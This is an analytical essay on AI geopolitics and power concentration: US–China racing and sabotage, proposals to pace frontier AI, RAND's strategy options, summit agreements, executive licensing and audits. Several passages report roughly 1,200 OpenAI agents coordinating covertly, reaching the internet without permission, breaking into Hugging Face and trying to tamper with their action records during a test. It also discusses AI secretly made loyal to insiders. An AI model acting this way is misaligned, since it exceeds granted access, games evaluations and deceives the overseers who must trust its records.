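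To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to explain in advance which actions would provoke which response. They recommend building large data centres far from cities and developing more ways to disable a project by cyberattack, so that rivals would not need to use missiles. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, which they compare to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. That treaty worked partly because interceptors and their radars were easy to count. Better software security would be much harder to observe, and the leader needs it anyway to protect against thieves and criminals.

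*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage could arise by default, but says it is very unclear how stable they would be. The historical evidence is mixed. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Low-level sabotage between superpowers therefore seems likely, but open attacks on each other's data centres would break with how nuclear powers have usually treated one another.

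### Dominance, lost control or war

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, from the group that sorted expert opinion into three doctrines, predicts that deterrence will fail. If no international agreement prevents dangerous AI, it predicts that superpowers will race until one achieves unchallengeable dominance, people lose control of the AI, or a losing superpower attacks the leader and starts a major war.

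The argument that rivals would go to war starts from the claim that once AI does AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If progress is predictable, or if rivals can see the leader's work, they would eventually realise that their position will never be better and attack while they still could. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a similar point about present policy. Americans may think a large lead would keep them safe, but China could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. The paper cites a 2025 report that warned Beijing might respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American AI effort.

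Much depends on the first step, which is plausible if the losing superpower is short of chips and cut off from the leader's ideas. It doesn't always hold, because equally equipped projects can stay the same number of months apart.

The paper's second major assumption is that access to AI decides everything else. Bauschard objects that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and that the United States might have the best model while China used AI in more factories. If the leader needed years to turn its models into weapons, a rival could use that time to respond by other means.

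Even a state that expects to lose the race may be wise not to attack. Suppose it believes the leader has a 30% chance of achieving dominance, and that striking the leader's data centres would cut this to 15%. If it considers dominance by a rival and nuclear war equally bad, the strike makes sense only if it carries less than a 15% chance of nuclear war. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition. Bombing the territory of a nuclear power probably would not, unless the attacker believed it was about to lose its own ability to retaliate. The prediction of war is most convincing in that case, but the leader would have to come much closer to being able to carry out a disarming first strike than anyone has so far.

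The three endings also depend on the paper's starting assumption that rivals reach no agreement. The paper acknowledges this, and its forecast is most useful as a warning about what could happen without an agreement.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Support for some kind of agreement grew quickly this summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the industry might have to pace its progress.

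Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

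His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The outside evaluators address the main problem in the two-developer race, because a company can more easily be cautious if it can see that its rivals are too.

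As Bauschard describes the plan, democracies could slow down for safety only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines possible legislation. It would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will begin with an experimental 14-day wait.

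*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how much these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

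If China kept going at full speed, the longer waiting period would cut two months from an American lead of four to nine months by the time AI research was fully automated. By the later milestone, it could use up nearly all of a short lead.

The actual loss of lead might be smaller, because a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. In the earlier example from Gan's model, the lag settled at six months. If the leader slowed by 20%, from 10 points a month to 8, the lag would eventually shrink only to five months.

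Parrack also thinks the United States can safely slow down, because its advantage is in compute and not in a few months of research. Suppose China had one unit of compute and used half of it for research. The United States, with nine units, could match that research and have 8.5 units left to run AI across its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China would have left. This argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio and the export controls that maintain it. A larger national total also wouldn't help much if China pooled its chips and American companies didn't.

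Critics object to the plan for opposite reasons. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks that slowing down would help America's main rival. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise absurdly small. It would add at most 84 days over the six further generations of Claude he imagines, and less in practice because older models could continue the research in the meantime.

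Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead would allow. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious about a deal, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Whether this is better than Amodei's plan depends mostly on how long it would take to learn to control much more capable AI, which nobody knows. The American lead could provide much of the time needed if a year or two is enough, but only a deal with China could provide a decade.

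Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Slowing everyone could protect the leader. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies had reason to want time to catch up, also responded favourably. Self-interest could explain why either side supports the plan, so their support is weak evidence that it is good.

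### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND has proposed a strategy for a government that doesn't know which of these arguments is right. It calls the strategy "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes RAND's seven basic approaches. The United States could:

- dominate AI and suppress other countries' programmes;
- develop superintelligence jointly in a group that includes China;
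- rely on voluntary commitments while preparing for accidents;
- seek a verified worldwide halt above certain thresholds;
- stop its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign projects;
- build protected settlements in case everything else fails;
- accelerate and trust competition to produce safety.

Unlike MAIM, which leaves every superpower exposed to sabotage, the fifth approach would have the United States restrain itself first and then enforce the limit on others.

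The right choice depends on how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether controls can stop a determined rival. Since nobody can answer these questions yet, RAND recommends investing in measures that would be useful under many of the possible answers. These include AI safety research, better knowledge of foreign AI projects and of where the world's chips are, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

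Much of this would be worth doing under any of the seven approaches, and verification technology takes time to develop. But some options won't stay open, because the United States can offer to give up a lead only while it has one, and it can't easily stop research that has already spread. Rivals may also struggle to tell a country that is keeping its options open from one that is preparing to dominate. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on the brakes.

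### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed on ways to talk about AI and on some limits to its military use. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). An incident channel could keep either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent or a failed data centre for an attack. It would help less with deliberate sabotage, because the saboteur could use it to deny responsibility.

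Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent kept this agreement separate from the competition over AI itself.

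The guardrails remain an intention until the two governments say what the guardrails require. The promise on military decisions is more specific, but it would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved an AI system's recommendation. None of the measures described so far limits how fast either country automates AI research. At the same Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips also continued.

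On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The negotiations would take place in the period when AI companies expect to finish handing their research to AI.

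## What would concentrated capability mean for everyone else?

An agreement between the United States and China would not settle who controls the strongest AI systems inside either country. Most limits on power work because powerful people need others, as a chief executive needs staff and a president needs officials and soldiers. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks hold only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A large lead in AI could create that imbalance inside a company, between a company and its government, or between countries.

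### When leaders need fewer people

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The threat worked because OpenAI could not build models without those employees. Employees could use the same leverage to stop a chief executive. Once AI systems do the research, a handful of executives could direct a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers and dismiss anyone who objected. If the executives also kept their best system secret, directors and regulators would not know what to check.

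An automated laboratory might leak less to spies, as Kokotajlo expects, but it would also have fewer people who could expose wrongdoing. Suppose an illegal scheme needs the help of 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%. People in a real organisation influence one another, so these odds are only illustrative.

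Coups also need people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the streets, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Citing *AI-enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two co-authors, Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could reduce the human support a group needs to seize power or tighten its hold. This danger is further off than the one inside companies, because governments would first have to hand much of their administration and armed forces to AI, and militaries adopt new technology slowly.

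Much would depend on whose orders the AI systems followed. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, which might make a coup harder than it is today. But a few people with access to the training process could secretly make the systems loyal to themselves, and those systems might build the same loyalty into their successors. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law and publishing the documents that describe how government systems should behave. Someone would still have to test whether the systems behaved as the documents described.

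### Could a company outrun its own government?

A company might gain power over its government by keeping a much better system than officials have, or by becoming the only supplier of something the state cannot do without. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, worry that a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases could give the company great economic power, or large advantages in hacking and persuasion.

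In the clearest test so far, the government won easily. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had found only a few simple software flaws, which other public models could also find. It still disabled both models for every customer late that day (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,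 2026).

Anthropic had just set the record on Epoch's index when a single letter took its best products off the market. Its offices, bank accounts and American staff remain subject to American law however good its software gets.

The government also had another supplier. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, the Pentagon would have had to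 accept its conditions, do without the best AI or take the company over.

The June order was a weaker test of whether officials can control research. Its terms left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models, so while it lasted, it widened the gap between what insiders and the public could use. Fist and colleagues worry about this gap. Officials also acted against models that hundreds of millions of people could use, and they would find it harder to notice a system that a company used only for its own research.

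A company that can persuade its government may not need to defeat it. Fist and colleagues give the example of the United Fruit Company, which they say used lobbying and public relations to orchestrate the coup in Guatemala in the 1950s. The American government organised the coup, though, and historians disagree about how much the company mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. An AI company could make a similar argument, because officials who fear China have a reason not to restrain the leading American company. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on new models could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell theirs abroad.

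A company with a lead of months could not openly defy the US government. It might escape the government's control if it hid a much larger lead, or if officials came to depend on the company before they understood how far ahead it was.

### Licensing without a licence

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. It gave the government access up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch on 8 July. But a White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration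 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

Critics on the left and right, including the Center for American Progress, call this a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly that the president has taken this power without a law from Congress and uses it in secret. For example, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know.

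The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. Their frustration is reasonable, because they cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

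Before the June order against Anthropic, Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a statute behind it. That may be right, but if a company complies with a request, there is no dispute for a court to decide. OpenAI complied, though it objected to making such limits the long-term default. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

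The administration has been much gentler about how companies do their research. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The companies would mostly police themselves. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

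Power over AI in the United States is therefore split. The executive branch can decide who gets a finished model, sometimes within hours, while the companies decide what to build and how much of the development work to leave to AI. Congress has so far had little say in these decisions.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most other countries have no frontier developer that they could tax, regulate or order to withdraw a model. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 of them and fears that many will lose nearly all their influence even as they get richer. A country that grew at 3% a year for 30 years would become 2.4 times as rich. Another that started level with it and grew at 10% would become 17 times as rich, so the first would have about a seventh of the second's income. People in the poorer country would live better than they do now, but their country would have little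 to offer the richer one and no real means of resisting it.

Leicht thinks access to advanced AI has already begun to divide countries. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. The first list included no companies or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic planned to expand it, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, a few American companies had a head start of about two months. Close allies were sometimes included, as when Britain's AISI helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release.

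A two-month delay matters little by itself when growth is slow. At 3.5% a year, two months of growth add about 0.6% to output, and even if output doubled every year, they would add only 12%. The delay matters more where AI systems compete directly, as in hacking or financial trading. In these areas, a defender needs a system about as good as the attacker's, even if its own would have seemed impressive a year earlier.

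Leicht sees a greater danger in how governments respond. A country that shuts out American AI to protect its own developers makes its other businesses less competitive, and then has to protect them too. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later opened them to the world, but their economies were growing faster than those of the countries they opened up to, whereas Europe's would be growing more slowly.

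Leicht proposes that other countries bargain with whatever stays scarce. AI developers need ASML's lithography machines, South Korean memory chips and Taiwanese processors. They will also need factories to make the robots and medicines that their systems design, which could give Germany, Italy, Japan and India something to trade. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht adds that an AI company promising to cure cancer still has to test its cures and build plants to make them. Patients take time to respond to a drug even if an AI designed it quickly, so countries that can run good trials may keep their bargaining power longer than countries that write software.

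Countries without such industries could offer data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Leicht thinks a developer might accept if a country could supply a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. He would rather countries made these deals with companies than with Washington, because the companies would then lobby against any restriction that made them break a contract. Britain's technology agreement with the United States, by contrast, ran into trouble after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks.

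The June order is a bad sign for this plan because it barred only foreigners. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the order did not violate equal access, since Americans lost Fable too, but they lost it because Anthropic saw no other way to comply immediately. A company that could check its customers' nationality might have cut off only foreigners. A data centre on foreign soil does give the host country something to withhold, though the host would be threatening a country it may also need for its defence.

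Scarce inputs may not stay scarce either, since a leader with much better AI might eventually replace even ASML. Leicht accepts that no economic position is permanent and hopes mainly that these will earn countries the money and time to find the next one.

### Would a careful leader be safer?

A large lead could also do some good by giving a developer time for safety work. A developer six months ahead of its rivals has time to stop and investigate a model that behaves strangely, but one only two weeks ahead has very little. If AI made safety research ten times faster, a three-month pause would be enough for work that would otherwise take two and a half years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a leader have a board approve firm limits on the authority of AI systems, increase oversight as research accelerates, and use automated research to improve safety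 as well as capability.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used a lead this way on a small scale, holding back a model that was very good at hacking while defenders used it to repair their systems. A coalition of democracies could do the same on a larger scale, and might deter attackers who knew its systems were far better than theirs. The approach works best for software, which defenders can repair quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

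All this assumes that the leader spends its extra time on safety. This summer, about 1,200 agents from OpenAI, one of the two leading developers at the time, began coordinating through a makeshift message board when they were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

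Close rivals may have encouraged OpenAI to take risks, and a more secure lead might have made it more patient. But if a leader that was years ahead lost control of its systems, nobody else would have AI good enough to contain them. The benefits of a large lead could outweigh this risk if the leader were very careful, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that it would be.

A leader that keeps control of its AI can still abuse it. Fist and colleagues recount how the Dutch East India Company won a world monopoly on nutmeg in the seventeenth century by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. Its directors answered to investors and officials in the Netherlands, and the islanders had no say. A coalition of democracies would have a similar weakness, though surely a milder one, because its voters could remove their governments but people elsewhere could not. A trustworthy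 government that gained the lead might also be followed by an untrustworthy one, with nobody left strong enough to oppose it.

### What the remedies would cost

The main proposals would restore different checks, and some of them pull against each other.

| Remedy | What it could do | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on internal research automation | Reveal how far a company's internal systems are ahead of its public ones | May give useful information to rivals |
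| Outside audits | Test what companies say about systems that outsiders cannot use | Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them |
| Pacing research | Stop the gap from growing faster than others can react | Delays benefits such as new medicines |
| Shared access | Give courts, legislatures, critics and allies comparable AI | Spreads dangerous abilities |
| Antitrust | Keep several independent suppliers in business | Slow, and may make companies race harder |

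Reporting is the easiest place to start, and current law requires little of it. California and New York make frontier companies publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but Fist and colleagues note that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to confidentially summarize the catastrophic risks from internal use.

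Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures, such as the share of research that AI systems do. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish such figures voluntarily, with legal requirements limited mostly to incidents, risk management and the documents that describe how models should behave. The voluntary approach looks too weak, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted. Confidential reports to the government would protect trade secrets, but they would also give the executive branch more information that the public lacks.

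Officials would need enough staff to understand the reports. Fist and colleagues recommend giving CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every nine hours at its October run rate.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's signatories will hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for their internal controls to follow in January. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Chan and colleagues suggest stronger arrangements, including accredited auditors who test systems before a company uses them internally, or inspectors based inside the company, as at American nuclear plants. Permanent inspectors would be harder to mislead, but they would also give spies new targets.

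Pacing could reduce concentration directly if it moved chips from internal research to customers. Fist and colleagues propose that the government define which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move people and compute into safety work or into making existing AI more widely available. They think AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today. But it is hard to decide whom to trust with the thresholds. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except its favourite. The current administration already restricts models under rules that it will not publish.

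Shared access would make such favouritism less useful. If Congress, the courts and both political parties could use the same systems as the president, none of them would have to rely on the president's AI to find out what the president was doing. Chan and colleagues also want citizens' groups to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. But wide access makes misuse and distillation easier, so Washington and the companies have been restricting it. Giving early access to vetted legislators, auditors and allied governments would be a reasonable compromise, provided the president did not do all the vetting.

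Antitrust law is poorly suited to dealing with a sudden lead. US law forbids companies to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but not by building a better product, so a company that pulled ahead by automating its research might break no law. Cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a court did not rule that Google had an illegal monopoly until August 2024. Enforcement could do more good early on, by blocking a merger between leading developers or an exclusive deal for scarce chips. This would preserve a second supplier, which the Pentagon needed this year. But antitrust law could also hinder safety, because a court may see an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel.
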